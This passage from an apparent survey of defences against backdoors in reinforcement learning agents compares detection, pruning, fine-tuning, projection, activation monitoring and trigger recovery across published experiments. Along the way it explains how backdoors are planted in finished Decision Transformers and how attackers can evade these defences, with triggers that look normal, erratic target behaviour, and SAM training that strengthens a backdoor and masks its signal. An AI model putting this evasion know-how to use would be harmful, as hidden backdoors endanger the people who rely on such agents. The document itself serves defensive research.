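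On this task, clustering worked better on the agents that drove well. Three agents had returns of at least 400 in normal conditions, close to the best clean agent's 440, and the F1 scores for these three were at least 0.68. The other six had returns between −34 and 221, and clustering failed on five of them. A network that has hardly learned to drive may not have learned useful features of the road or the trigger. But the pattern didn't hold for the robots. On Half-Cheetah, eight of the nine agents ran well, yet the highest F1 score for clustering was 0.16.

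Gong and colleagues suggest that the driving trigger was easier to find because it was a white patch that contrasted with the pixels around it. On the robots, the trigger was three velocity readings with ordinary values. Results from one driving agent support this explanation. The trigger lowered the agent's return by only 9.1%, yet clustering found all the poisoned data, with a precision of 89.3%. The network represented the patch distinctly even though the patch hardly affected the agent's driving, so detection depended more on how conspicuous the trigger was than on how much harm it did.

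The lack of classes is a likely cause of the failures on the robots. Too little poison can't explain them, because a poison rate of 10% is typical of the early tests on classifiers. The robots' actions are continuous, and the paper describes clustering all the observations together instead of grouping them by action first. K-means may therefore have separated different phases of a stride instead of poisoned and clean observations. Raw spectral scores aren't comparable between classes, so Tamang converts them to ranks within each class, which isn't possible when all the observations are in a single pool.

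The type of attack probably also mattered. The attack had no target action and trained the agent to take the worst action in each state. The last layers of a network largely determine its action, so poisoned states that lead to many different actions may not have similar activations there.

Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile with the method. For one Walker2D agent, clustering had a recall of 78.9% and a precision of 10%. If a tenth of the examples were poisoned, it must have flagged about 79% of all examples, far above the size rule's 35% limit. Several other entries have the same problem. Either the researchers didn't apply the rule to every agent, or the data they tested contained less than 10% poison. The perfect and near-perfect driving results don't have this inconsistency.

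Gong and colleagues also tested only detection. With an offline dataset, they could have deleted the flagged examples, trained new agents and measured the return with the trigger present. Le and colleagues found with models of code that the share of poison a filter removes poorly predicts whether the backdoor survives, so detection results alone are not enough. *UNIDOOR* (January 2025), a paper on another attack, still described filtering training samples as an unexplored defence for deep reinforcement learning. That overlooks the detection tests, but it is fair for filtering followed by retraining, which none of the five attack papers reports.

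### Decision Transformers

Some newer offline reinforcement learning agents are trained to predict sequences. A Decision Transformer takes recent states and actions, together with the return still to be collected at each step, and predicts the next action. It learns to reproduce the actions in its dataset instead of estimating which actions lead to high rewards. An operator specifies a high return, and the network predicts the action an agent achieving that return would take.

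In *TrojanTO*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) attacked such agents after training. Their attacker obtains a finished model, modifies its weights using a small number of trajectories and passes it on. The original training data contain no poison, and the user never receives the data that planted the backdoor. Spectral signatures and activation clustering in their original form fail here because the user has no poisoned data to inspect, regardless of what the activations look like.

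The researchers had to change the methods' purpose to test them at all. Their version of spectral analysis learns what activations look like on normal data and flags any input that deviates too far. It checks inputs to a finished model instead of filtering a training set. They tested it at five thresholds on the three simulated robots whose backdoors had worked every time.

| Threshold | Hopper: triggers found | Hopper: false alarms | Half-Cheetah: triggers found | Half-Cheetah: false alarms | Walker2D: triggers found | Walker2D: false alarms |
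|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 8% | 100% | 37% | 1% | 32% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 5% | 100% | 15% | 0% | 12% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 4% | 100% | 3% | 0% | 4% |
| 2.5 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 3.0 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Dai and colleagues call the detector impractical because its results vary so much, and a defender who had to choose one threshold in advance would probably agree. On Half-Cheetah, however, the signal was strong, because the detector caught every trigger with 3% false alarms at a threshold of 2.0. At 2.5 it caught none, so all the triggered inputs must have had nearly the same score. That makes sense if the backdoor forces the network towards one fixed action, and so towards similar activations.

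On the other two robots, the detector flagged clean inputs more often than triggered ones. At the lowest threshold on Walker2D, it flagged 32% of clean inputs and 1% of triggered ones. So the triggered inputs did differ from clean ones, but they were unusually close to normal. Saha and colleagues' hidden triggers had the same effect on image classifiers. A detector that flags only large deviations misses such inputs.

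Activation clustering had a precision and a recall of 0%. To explain this, the researchers plotted the activations of a clean model and a backdoored model and found that the two sets of points overlapped almost completely. But both models were processing clean trajectories, so the plot doesn't show whether triggered states stand out. Activation clustering compares inputs with and without the trigger inside a single backdoored model. An attacker trains a backdoored model to behave like the original when there is no trigger, so we would expect similar activations on clean data from any successful backdoor.

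The paper's other, more useful explanation is that a Decision Transformer processes three kinds of input (states, actions and remaining returns), whose activations differ from one another much more than a trigger changes the activation of a state. K-means with two clusters would therefore separate the kinds of input instead of separating triggered states from clean ones. If the three kinds are equally common, a cluster containing only one of them would hold a third of the data. That is just under the usual 35% limit for flagging a cluster, so the method could flag the whole cluster and still miss every trigger.

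If this is right, the defender might fix the failure by clustering the activations for states separately, as Chen and colleagues did for each class. The defender knows which inputs are states, so this is possible, and the 0% result doesn't rule out that it would work. The method would still require some triggered inputs, which the user of a finished model normally doesn't have.

### Do triggers leave a trace in an agent's activations?

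A method that examines one state at a time may also miss an attack that unfolds over several. *BLAST* (2025) plants a backdoor in one member of a team of cooperating agents. The trigger is a pattern over several steps, and the harmful actions follow it. Neither spectral signatures nor activation clustering detected the attack.

*BLAST* explains this by noting that no single input contains both the trigger and the harmful action, whereas in a poisoned image the trigger and the wrong label belong to the same example. The paper suggests looking for anomalies in whole sequences, and calls this an open problem. A defender with the model file can easily record activations over time, but it is hard to know which parts of a long trajectory to compare with each other.

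*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) also gives direct evidence that triggers can leave a trace in an agent's activations. It studied in-distribution triggers, which consist of elements that look normal in the environment but almost never occur together by chance. Such a trigger is hard to notice in the input, but in the experiments the policy network's activations were distinct when it was present, however well the environment concealed it.

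That result conflicts with the one for the traffic controller, whose trigger was also a rare combination of normal values. The agents, triggers and methods were different. Vyas and colleagues trained a classifier on activations from clean samples of the environment and used it to flag abnormal ones while the agent was running, rather than using an algorithm to split a mixture of clean and poisoned data into two groups. Even small classifiers prevented harmful actions with considerable accuracy, but the defender needs an environment known to be free of triggers.

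## Do pruning and fine-tuning work on reinforcement learning policies?

Someone who downloads a finished agent can't use spectral signatures or activation clustering, but can still prune and fine-tune it. In tests so far, fine-tuning almost completely disabled one backdoor but left most of another in place, and pruning damaged agents before it removed their backdoors. The main tests tried pruning and fine-tuning separately, so they don't show how well fine-pruning, the combination Liu and colleagues designed for classifiers, works on agents.

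### From images to episodes

A defender can apply fine-pruning to an agent by using episodes in a trusted environment instead of clean images, and return instead of accuracy. The defender prunes the neurons that are least active in those episodes until the return falls below a chosen limit, and then fine-tunes the agent.

Fine-tuning is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, because an agent's states have no correct labels. A defender with a trusted environment can continue training the agent there and use the rewards to correct its policy. Without one, the defender can train the agent to copy the actions in trusted trajectories, but the agent will copy any mistakes in them too.

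Return is also a noisier measure than accuracy on a fixed test set. It varies between episodes because of starting positions and random events, so a defender must run many episodes after each round of pruning to detect a small drop.

### Small changes can compound

A classifier that mislabels one image still sees the next image as before. When an agent makes a mistake, it changes the state it sees next. Suppose pruning makes a walking robot take a wrong action with probability ε at each step, and a single wrong action makes it fall and earn nothing for the rest of an episode of T steps. A fall at step t costs the reward for the remaining T − t steps. For small ε, the expected loss, measured in steps, is about

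ε(T − 1) + ε(T − 2) + … + ε ≈ εT²/2

If any error ends a 1,000-step episode, an error rate of one in 10,000 actions reduces the return by about 50 steps of reward, or 5%. A rate of one in 1,000 reduces it by about 37%. The same error rates would lower a classifier's accuracy by 0.01 and 0.1 percentage points.

Real agents recover from many errors, so this is close to the worst case. But their ability to recover may depend on neurons that the defender has wrongly judged to be idle. A robot that walks well rarely stumbles, so the neurons it uses to regain its balance may be almost inactive in the recorded episodes. If pruning removes those neurons and also makes the robot stumble more often, the return could collapse. The defender would see the damage by running the pruned agent in new episodes, but not from recorded trajectories alone, which contain only states that an earlier policy visited.

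### Neurons that fall silent without an attack

Fine-pruning assumes that a neuron that barely activates on clean inputs may be part of a backdoor. But in deep reinforcement learning, many neurons become nearly inactive during ordinary training. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues described this in 2023 as the dormant neuron phenomenon. They called a neuron dormant if its average activation was a tiny fraction of the average for its layer, and found that the share of dormant neurons grew as agents trained. One cause is that an agent's training targets keep changing as its policy improves.

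A large number of silent neurons is therefore no evidence of a backdoor. Deleting them could still remove a backdoor if they include the neurons that detect the trigger. If they don't, deleting them leaves the backdoor in place, as with the decoys that a prepared attacker can create in a classifier.

Whether fine-tuning can change a dormant neuron also depends on the activation function. In many classifiers the function is flat wherever a neuron is dormant, so fine-tuning can't change that neuron. Agents for control tasks often use the hyperbolic tangent instead, whose slope is 1 − a² at an activation of a. The slope is steepest when a neuron is dormant (a = 0), so fine-tuning can change its incoming weights. Clean training can hardly change neurons stuck near 1 or −1, which fine-pruning would never select for removal.

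### Pruning a Decision Transformer

Dai and colleagues backdoored trained Decision Transformers, then tried two kinds of pruning on them. The first removed the neurons with the smallest weights. The second removed the neurons whose activations changed most when the trigger was present, so a defender would already need to have the trigger to use it.

The table gives results for the three simulated robots together. Performance, shown before and after pruning, is the return without the trigger as a share of the clean model's return. Every attack succeeded 100% of the time before pruning.

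| Share pruned | Smallest weights: attack success | Smallest weights: performance | Strongest reaction: attack success | Strongest reaction: performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 84% → 66% | 92% | 85% → 67% |
| 2% | 100% | 87% → 80% | 67% | 88% → 76% |
| 5% | 100% | 78% → 50% | 57% | 63% → 41% |
| 10% | 100% | 82% → 56% | 57% | 72% → 44% |
| 20% | 100% | 80% → 29% | 33% | 72% → 38% |

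Removing neurons with small weights never weakened the backdoor, although it lowered performance by up to 51 points. Knowing the trigger made pruning more effective, but the attack still worked a third of the time after the agent had lost about half its performance.

These averages may combine different outcomes for different robots. Attack success was 66.7% at pruning rates of 2%, 3% and 4%, as it would be if pruning had removed the backdoor from one robot and left it fully intact in the other two. The paper describes the same set-up for every row, yet performance before pruning ranged from 63% to 88%, so small differences between rows mean little.

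Neither method tests the idea behind fine-pruning, because neither targets neurons with low activation on clean inputs, and no fine-tuning followed the pruning. The methods also pruned less. Liu and colleagues could remove most of a layer from their classifiers with little loss of accuracy, whereas the Decision Transformers had already lost much of their performance at 5% pruning.

Dai and colleagues suggest that backdoors may work differently when actions are continuous. The type of network may also matter. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) applied fine-pruning to a transformer that classifies rows of a table, and had to remove half of the output neurons in its feed-forward layers to eliminate the backdoor. Clean accuracy fell steadily during pruning, which suggests that the backdoor and the normal task shared neurons. Fine-tuning on 20,000 clean examples then restored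 most of the accuracy. The defence worked, but the researchers stopped pruning when they saw that the backdoor was gone, which a real defender can't observe.

### Why did fine-tuning work on one agent and not another?

Fine-tuning was the most effective of the five defences that Dai and colleagues tried. They trained the backdoored Half-Cheetah model on ten clean trajectories for 10,000 steps, a tenth of the original training. Attack success fell to nearly zero, and the robot still ran well.

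Fine-tuning was much less successful in *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on the Atari game Surround, where two players leave walls behind them and try not to crash. The attacker supplies only a practice opponent, which the user downloads to train an agent against. The opponent makes only legal moves and has no access to the agent's observations, rewards or weights. The trigger is the opponent doing nothing for four consecutive steps, and the agent learns to respond by doing nothing for four steps too. After 128,000 further steps of training against normal opponents, the trigger still worked 69.5% of the time, down from 83.2%.

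| | Half-Cheetah | Surround |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Decision Transformer | Network with a memory of earlier steps |
| How the attacker planted the backdoor | By modifying a finished model | Through an opponent during the agent's training |
| Trigger | Altered values in one state | Four steps of an opponent's behaviour |
| Data for fine-tuning | Ten recorded trajectories | New games against normal opponents |
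| What the agent learned from | Recorded actions | Rewards |
| Length of fine-tuning | 10,000 updates | 128,000 game steps |
| Attack success | 100% → nearly 0% | 83.2% → 69.5% |

The lengths are hard to compare because the steps are different units. With the settings Dai and colleagues appear to have used, each update covers 64 sequences of 20 time steps, so 10,000 updates process 12.8 million time steps. Ten Half-Cheetah trajectories contain about 10,000 time steps, so the model would have seen each time step more than a thousand times. By this measure, the Surround agent had far less fine-tuning. More fine-tuning might have helped, but the agent's trigger success had levelled off at around 70% over the last 25,000 steps.

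Recorded actions also give more detailed corrections than rewards do. When the Half-Cheetah model is trained to copy a trajectory, it gets a target for each of its six action values at every step. The Surround agent learned only from rewards, and normal play left little to correct because it was already winning. Its average return without the trigger was 9.0 before fine-tuning and 9.4 after.

How the attacker planted the backdoor may matter just as much. The attacker changed the Decision Transformer after it had learned its task, using only ten trajectories. Its weights may still have been close to those of a clean model, which would make the change easy to undo. The Surround agent learned the game and the backdoor together, so it had no earlier clean policy to return to.

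The triggers also differed, but by design neither appeared in the defender's data, so the difference in triggers alone can't explain the results. Liu, Cullen and colleagues argue that fine-tuning against normal opponents has the same effect as reducing the share of triggered play in training, and that their attack needs very little triggered play. In Pong, one version of the agent responded to the trigger 33.4% of the time when the opponent started the trigger with a probability of 1%, and 34.4% of the time at 3%. A defender who could reconstruct the trigger could train the agent against it directly.

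An earlier test on competitive games was consistent with the Surround result. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors in simulated wrestlers and runners whose networks also had a memory. The trigger was again an opponent that stood still, and fine-tuning weakened the backdoor without removing it. The researchers deliberately chose behaviour that normal opponents don't show, so ordinary games would rarely teach the agent how to handle it.

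The two measures of success also make the contrast look sharper than it is. Dai and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if every action value was within a set tolerance of the attacker's target, so a small change in one value could make the attack count as a failure. They report that the fine-tuned model's actions were still close to the target when the trigger was present, so some of the backdoor survived. The paper doesn't say how much it still affected the robot's running.

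In Surround, the opposite happened, and the damage fell more than the success rate suggests. When the opponent spent 5% of its steps on the trigger, the trigger lowered the agent's return by 2.0 points before fine-tuning and by only 0.7 points afterwards. Spending 30% of steps on the trigger was still very harmful after fine-tuning, though the agent's return rose from 0.7 to 3.1.

Fine-tuning results varied just as widely between the original classifiers. Researchers would have to test the differences one at a time to find out which matters for agents, for example by fine-tuning the Surround agent on recorded games.

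### Training methods that keep a network able to learn

Agents can gradually lose the ability to learn during long training, a problem called plasticity loss. Developers counter it with methods that constrain weights, reset neurons or change how training updates the network. Several of these methods resemble backdoor defences. For instance, ReDo resets dormant neurons. Spectral normalisation divides a layer's weights by their largest singular value, the same quantity that CLP uses to choose which channels to prune.

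In *Angel or Demon*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran 14,664 experiments on how such methods affect backdoors. They tested seven methods and five combinations with four attacks on nine control tasks, ranging from balancing a pole to moving simulated robots. In half of the experiments the attacker planted the backdoor while the agent was first learning its task, and in the other half by retraining a finished agent. The methods were active while the attacker was planting the backdoor, so the experiments show whether a method makes a backdoor harder to plant, not whether it can clean an infected agent.

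When the attacker planted the backdoor during the original training, the effects were mostly modest. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer, had the largest average effect, reducing attack success by 8.8%. The effects were larger when the attacker retrained a finished agent, as the table shows. The last column gives normal performance on a scale where 1 is the target for the task.

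| Method | Attack success, classic control | Attack success, physics control | Attack success, robots | Normal performance, robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 23.4% | 17.8% | 0.75 |
| Shrink and perturb (shrinks weights and adds noise) | 72.6% | 19.5% | 10.8% | 0.52 |
| Weight clipping (caps large weights) | 60.4% | 27.6% | 9.6% | 0.54 |
| Spectral normalisation | 63.1% | 24.3% | 15.7% | 0.57 |
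| Weight decay (penalises large weights) | 72.0% | 25.1% | 16.3% | 0.61 |
| Layer normalisation | 72.9% | 17.8% | 12.5% | 0.57 |
| ReDo | 73.6% | 21.3% | 15.2% | 0.61 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) | 68.4% | 29.5% | 32.6% | 0.81 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that SAM strengthens backdoors and the other six methods weaken them, but the results in their table are less consistent. SAM lowered attack success on the classic tasks, and weight clipping raised it on the physics tasks. In a further test of one attack on the physics tasks, attack success was 18% without clipping and between 24% and 31% at five clipping limits. Ma and colleagues still count this as mitigation because the agents' normal performance fell.

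Six of the methods also made backdoored robots much worse at their normal task. That makes an attack easier to notice, but it doesn't give the user a good agent. The methods hardly affected performance when there was no attack.

About three quarters of SAM's effect on the robots comes from one of the four attacks, introduced in *TrojDRL*. That attack's success rate rose from 34.4% to 77.8%, while another attack's fell slightly.

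ReDo's small effect is evidence against the idea that dormant neurons carry the backdoor. It repeatedly resets the most dormant neurons, yet attack success on the classic tasks was the same with and without it. However, the attacker was still training the agent between resets, so the agent could have relearned the backdoor. A defender who reset the same neurons and then trained only on clean episodes might do better.

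#### Three proposed mechanisms

To explain the results, Ma and colleagues looked inside the networks and found that planting a backdoor made a few weights unusually large. They say that weight clipping, shrink and perturb, and ReDo damage the connections the backdoor uses, along with some the normal task uses, and that the two tasks then compete to rebuild them. If backdoors in Decision Transformers also depend on a few large weights, that would explain why removing neurons with small weights didn't help Dai and colleagues.

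For spectral normalisation, weight decay and layer normalisation, the proposed mechanism concerns gradients, the directions in which training on a given state would change the weights. Ma and colleagues compared the gradients gᵢ and gⱼ for pairs of states using

gᵢ · gⱼ / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖gⱼ‖)

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the example they show, the value for a triggered state and ordinary states was close to 0 without any of the methods, and close to 1 with spectral normalisation. The backdoor then has to share its connections with the normal task, which makes it harder to keep stable while the agent is still learning.

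A value near 0 would also help explain why fine-tuning can fail. A small training step along one gradient barely changes the error on a state whose gradient is at right angles to the first. Fine-tuning on clean episodes would then leave the agent's response to the trigger almost unchanged, even if none of the neurons involved were dormant.

SAM works differently. At each step it moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that increases the error most, calculates the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Training therefore favours solutions that still work when the weights change slightly. The error rises especially steeply around a backdoor, so SAM gives more weight to the examples that plant it. Under simplifying assumptions, Ma and colleagues prove that SAM multiplies a triggered example's influence in the backdoor's direction by

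1 + ρλ‖r‖² / ‖g‖³

where g is the gradient for the whole batch of examples, r the part of it at right angles to the backdoor's direction, and λ the curvature of the error in that direction. If ρ = 0.01 and both gradients have a length of about 1, the factor is 1.01 for a curvature of 1 and 2 for a curvature of 100.

Researchers have used SAM on classifiers for the opposite purpose, to improve fine-tuning as a defence. The two results are compatible because the defender applies SAM to clean data, which contain no triggered examples to amplify. For an agent, the effect of SAM would depend on who uses it and when. A backdoor planted with SAM might also be harder to find with ANP, which looks for neurons that cause errors when their weights change slightly.

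#### Combining the methods

Developers often use several of these methods together. Combining weight clipping with layer normalisation protected the robots less than either method alone, with an attack success rate of 16.5%. Three combinations that included SAM raised the rate to between 37% and 42%, more than SAM did alone. In the paper's results on the physics tasks, however, attack success was slightly lower with two of these three combinations than with no method.

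Users can't rely on a developer's choice of methods to protect them, because an attacker who retrains the finished agent can change those methods. Ma and colleagues note that the attacker can switch off weight clipping or ReDo, while removing spectral or layer normalisation would probably ruin the agent.

They also suggest watching for a sudden change in the sharpness of the error surface, measured by its largest curvature, as a sign that someone is planting a backdoor. In their experiments, backdoor attacks widened the range of this measure by 635%. But its normal scale varies from single digits in one task to tens of thousands in another, so no single threshold would work. SAM also flattens the surface, so it would hide the signal in the agents whose backdoors it strengthens most.

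## What do defences built for reinforcement learning require instead?

Defences designed for agents mainly need a place to run the agent, either an environment the defender trusts or a simulator. None of those described here needs the original training data, and several work without reading or changing the weights. But each assumes something about the trigger, for example that it looks unusual or reduces the agent's reward.

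### Projecting observations onto a safe subspace

The spectral signatures defence finds the directions in which activations vary most. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies the same mathematics to the agent's observations. The defender has downloaded a policy and lacks the resources to retrain it, but can run it in an environment free of triggers. For example, a car owner might test a driving policy on a closed track. The attacker can later add a trigger to the agent's observations, but this doesn't change the real state of the environment.

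The defence has four steps:

1. Run the suspect policy for n clean episodes and take one observation from each.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of these observations and its eigenvectors.
3. Keep the d eigenvectors û₁, …, û_d with the largest eigenvalues. The directions they span are the safe subspace.
4. When the agent is in use, project each observation s onto the safe subspace and give the policy the result:

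Proj(s) = û₁(û₁ · s) + … + û_d(û_d · s)

Projection is linear, so if the attacker adds a trigger f to a state s, the policy receives Proj(s + f) = Proj(s) + Proj(f). If f is at right angles to every eigenvector the defender kept, Proj(f) is zero and the policy receives only Proj(s).

In spectral signatures, the data contain the poison, so the top direction points towards it. Here the data are clean, so the top directions describe normal variation, and the defender hopes that the trigger lies in directions where normal observations hardly vary. In one test, which shows the ideal case, the agent played the Atari game Boxing and observed 32 bytes of the game's memory. One byte was always zero in normal play. When the attacker set it to 255, the agent walked up to its opponent and took punches without fighting back. The projection sets that byte back to zero because it never varies in clean play.

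#### What the theorem guarantees

Bharti and colleagues prove a limit on how much return the defended agent can lose. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace, and that triggered observations have an average length of at most B. They also assume that a small change in the observation changes the policy's action probabilities by at most L times as much. With probability at least 1 − δ, the defended agent's return under attack is then below the best possible return by at most

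L/(1 − γ)² · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + error

if the number of clean samples is at least

n ≥ C · d · B²L²K⁴‖Σ‖² · (D + log(2/δ)) / (g² (1 − γ)⁴ · error²)

Here D is the number of values in an observation, Σ is the covariance matrix of clean observations, λ₁ to λ_D are its eigenvalues in decreasing order, ‖Σ‖ is the largest eigenvalue, and g is the gap λ_d − λ_{d+1}. K measures how extreme clean observations can be, and C is a constant.

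The first term in the limit comes from the normal information that the projection discards, and more data can't reduce it. It is zero only if clean observations don't vary outside the safe subspace. The second term comes from estimating the subspace from a finite sample, and halving it takes four times as many samples. A small gap g also raises the number needed, because it makes it hard to tell which directions belong in the subspace.

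The formula isn't a practical guide to sample size, because with γ = 0.99 the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁴ alone is 100 million. No agent can lose more than 1/(1 − γ) = 100 in return, so the first term also leaves the limit uninformative unless L times the square root is below 0.01.

The theorem covers the whole return because a triggered action can look harmless when the agent takes it. In one of the paper's examples, the trigger leads the agent to take an immediate reward of 1 and nothing afterwards, when it could have earned a reward at every later step. A defender who checked only the immediate reward would see an improvement, but with γ = 0.99 the agent's return is 1 instead of a possible 99.

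#### The original tests

In Bharti and colleagues' tests on Boxing and Breakout, the trigger was a 6 × 6 pixel square in a corner, which made the agent stop moving. With enough clean samples, the defended agent recovered its normal performance in both games. They used up to 24 samples for Boxing and up to 36,864 for Breakout, where each observation is a stack of four 84 × 84 pixel images, or 28,224 values.

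The projection discards information the agent needs if d, the dimension of the safe subspace, is too small, and lets the trigger through if d is too large. Bharti and colleagues set d at the first sharp drop in the eigenvalues, which was at 24 dimensions for Boxing and about 20,000 for Breakout. The safe subspace for Breakout therefore covered most of the observation space, and the defence removed only directions in which clean screens barely varied.

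### Triggers inside the safe subspace

Vyas and colleagues repeated the Breakout experiment with an in-distribution trigger. They replaced the white square with a tile missing from the wall of bricks where the rules of the game would not produce a gap. Projection didn't improve the agent's performance under attack, however many clean samples they used. Increasing d to as much as 28,000 made little difference either.

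The likely reason is that tiles disappear in every normal game as the ball hits them. The pixels in the wall therefore vary a lot in clean data, and the safe subspace has to include them. The trigger is unusual in its combination of tiles, which a linear projection can't detect.

Results also differ for the simple triggers that projection was designed to remove. Projection worked well in *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026), where it raised the agent's Breakout score with the trigger from 16.3 to 21.5 and lowered its clean score only from 22.9 to 21.5. In *BehaviorGuard*, it raised the Breakout score under attack from 33 to 221 but reduced the clean score from 445 to 212. Clean scores in two other games also fell by about half. The agents in the two papers were different, as the scores show, and a stronger agent may depend on finer details that projection removes. Dai and colleagues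 also found that projection reduced the task performance of their Decision Transformers.

The projection is also slow. Applying it to one Breakout observation takes roughly D², or 800 million, multiplications. In *BehaviorGuard*'s tests, 1,000 episodes took 1.29 hours with projection and 14 minutes without it, after almost an hour of preparation. Vyas and colleagues report that the method took several days to run, longer than training the agent had.

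#### A radio network with eight clean states

Projection is much less demanding when observations have fewer values. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to mobile phone networks, whose operators can install control programs from outside vendors. Such a program may arrive as a file that the operator can run but not inspect or retrain, which rules out fine-pruning. Each observation contains eight measurements, such as data rate and signal strength, at each of 20 time steps, for a total of 160 values. The defence projects these values onto 20 directions.

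The defence recovered 100% of the return lost to each of four attacks. Uddin and colleagues normally used 2,048 clean states to estimate the subspace, but eight gave the same result.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had removed the part of each trigger inside the safe subspace, leaving only the part that projection deletes. The task is also very simple. The program chooses between two actions, one of which always counts as harmful, so a defence could restore the return even if it destroyed most of the information in the observation. Almost all the measured damage comes from a fixed penalty for choosing the harmful action. The attack reduced the return to −4.91 with a penalty of 0.12 per step, but only to −0.16 with no penalty.

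The more informative test used the full triggers, which alter the same measurements the program relies on. For each trigger, the researchers calculated the length of the part outside the safe subspace as a share of the trigger's total length. They also tried an autoencoder trained on clean observations, which can learn nonlinear patterns.

| Attack | Share of the trigger outside the safe subspace | Return recovered by projection | Return recovered by the autoencoder |
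|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

Projection failed in three of the four cases, even when two thirds of the trigger's length was outside the subspace. An alarm based on how much of an observation the projection removes did no better than chance against two of these attacks and only slightly better against the third. Some triggered observations were closer to the safe subspace than clean ones. The autoencoder did much better, but it was tested on the same simple task with one right answer.

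The data assumed to be clean must also be free of triggers. When a tenth of the states used to estimate the subspace contained the full BadRL trigger, recovery fell from 99.9% to zero, because the trigger had become part of the normal variation. META-SIFT reports the same weakness in defences for classifiers.

### Monitoring a running agent's activations

After projection had failed on the missing tile, Vyas and colleagues looked for triggers in the agent's activations. They switched to a small grid where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. A river of lava with one safe gap crosses the grid, and three more lava squares lie elsewhere. The trigger is a cross, formed when the three squares line up with the river. When it appears, the backdoored agent walks into the lava. In 1,000 episodes without the trigger, this agent and a clean one both succeeded about 95% of the time.

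The defender builds the detector from clean episodes alone:

1. Run the agent for 10,000 clean episodes and record the activations of its policy network.
2. For each neuron, find a low and a high quantile, for example the values that 2% and 98% of its activations fall below.
3. In a new episode, count the activations that fall outside these ranges.
4. Raise an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold.

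The count matters because each neuron's range runs from its 2% quantile to its 98% quantile, so every neuron is outside its range on 4% of clean inputs. With these quantiles, the best version detected 92% of episodes with the trigger and raised false alarms in 3% of episodes without it.

Vyas and colleagues compared nine pairs of quantiles at 80 thresholds each, and picked the best using episodes that contained the trigger. A defender couldn't do this, but could set the threshold on clean episodes to allow, say, 3% false alarms. The choice of quantiles doesn't seem to matter much, since most of the nine pairs had an AUROC above 0.95. The larger uncertainty is whether the result holds beyond the one trigger and one small environment tested. This kind of detector would also miss the triggered inputs on two of Dai and colleagues' robots, because those inputs looked more normal than clean ones.

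The detector needs to read activations but doesn't change weights. It only raises an alarm, so the user also needs a safe fallback, such as handing a car back to its driver. The published rates are for whole episodes, but an alarm helps only if it comes before the agent reaches the lava.

### Recovering the trigger

A defender who can reconstruct the trigger can teach the agent to ignore it. Neural Cleanse looks for a small pattern that sends every image to one label, and defenders can adapt it to agents by replacing labels with actions. Kiourti and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can evade this search by making the trigger cause erratic behaviour, which leaves no single target action to find.

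Neural Cleanse has also done badly when there is a target. In Chen, Chin and colleagues' test on Breakout, it lowered the backdoored agent's clean score from 22.9 to 8.2 and its score with the trigger present from 16.3 to 6.5, so the agent did better without the defence even under attack. In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) used Neural Cleanse to detect triggered steps in three Atari games, with an average AUROC of 0.71. One likely problem is that the ball in Breakout or Pong is only a few pixels wide, so a small pattern that changes the agent's action may just look like a ball.

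#### PolicyCleanse: an opponent that searches for the trigger

In a two-player game, the trigger can be something the opponent does, which no pattern of pixels can reproduce. For this case, *PolicyCleanse* (2022) trains a new opponent that earns reward whenever the suspect agent loses reward. If the agent has a backdoor, this opponent may discover a sequence of actions after which the agent's reward drops sharply. The defender then fine-tunes the agent on a mixture of normal episodes and episodes containing that sequence.

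The search does not need access to the agent's weights, which only the repair changes. The defender must be able to run the agent in its environment and see the observations and rewards.

#### BIRD and SHINE

*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) treats trigger recovery as an optimisation problem. The defender needs a clean environment, but no knowledge of the attack and no access to the training process. According to Guo and Huang, BIRD also needs the agent's value network, a second network that estimates future rewards and that some suppliers may not provide.

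Once BIRD has recovered a trigger, it removes the neurons that are sensitive to the backdoor and fine-tunes the policy. This resembles fine-pruning, but the defender can choose neurons by their reaction to the recovered trigger instead of assuming that dormant neurons carry the backdoor. In Chen, Chin and colleagues' test on Pong, BIRD raised the score under attack from 0.03 to 0.96, compared with 1.00 for the undefended agent without the trigger. On Breakout, the score under attack rose from 16.3 to 19.9, but the clean score fell from 22.9 to 19.9.

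SHINE, a 2024 method by Yuan, Guo and colleagues, is for a defender whose environment may already contain triggers. It reconstructs the trigger and retrains the policy to suppress it. SHINE works without clean data but needs complete episodes, so it can't stop a harmful action as the agent takes it.

SHINE did very well in *BehaviorGuard*'s tests, but Chen, Chin and colleagues couldn't reproduce the performance SHINE's inventors had reported, even with the official code and after several emails with the first author. They left it out of their comparison.

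### Watching the agent's behaviour

A trigger has to change what the agent does, whatever the trigger looks like. Two methods from 2026 therefore look for unusual behaviour and ignore the trigger's form.

#### BehaviorGuard

BehaviorGuard compares the agent's action probabilities with those in clean runs. If p_k is the probability of action k at the current step, and μ_k and σ_k are its mean and standard deviation in the clean runs, the drift score is

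½ Σ_k ((p_k − μ_k)/σ_k)²

Suppose an agent has four actions, each with a mean probability of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A step at which every probability is one standard deviation from its mean scores 2. If a trigger raises one probability to 0.85 and lowers the others to 0.05, the score is ½(12² + 3 × 4²) = 96.

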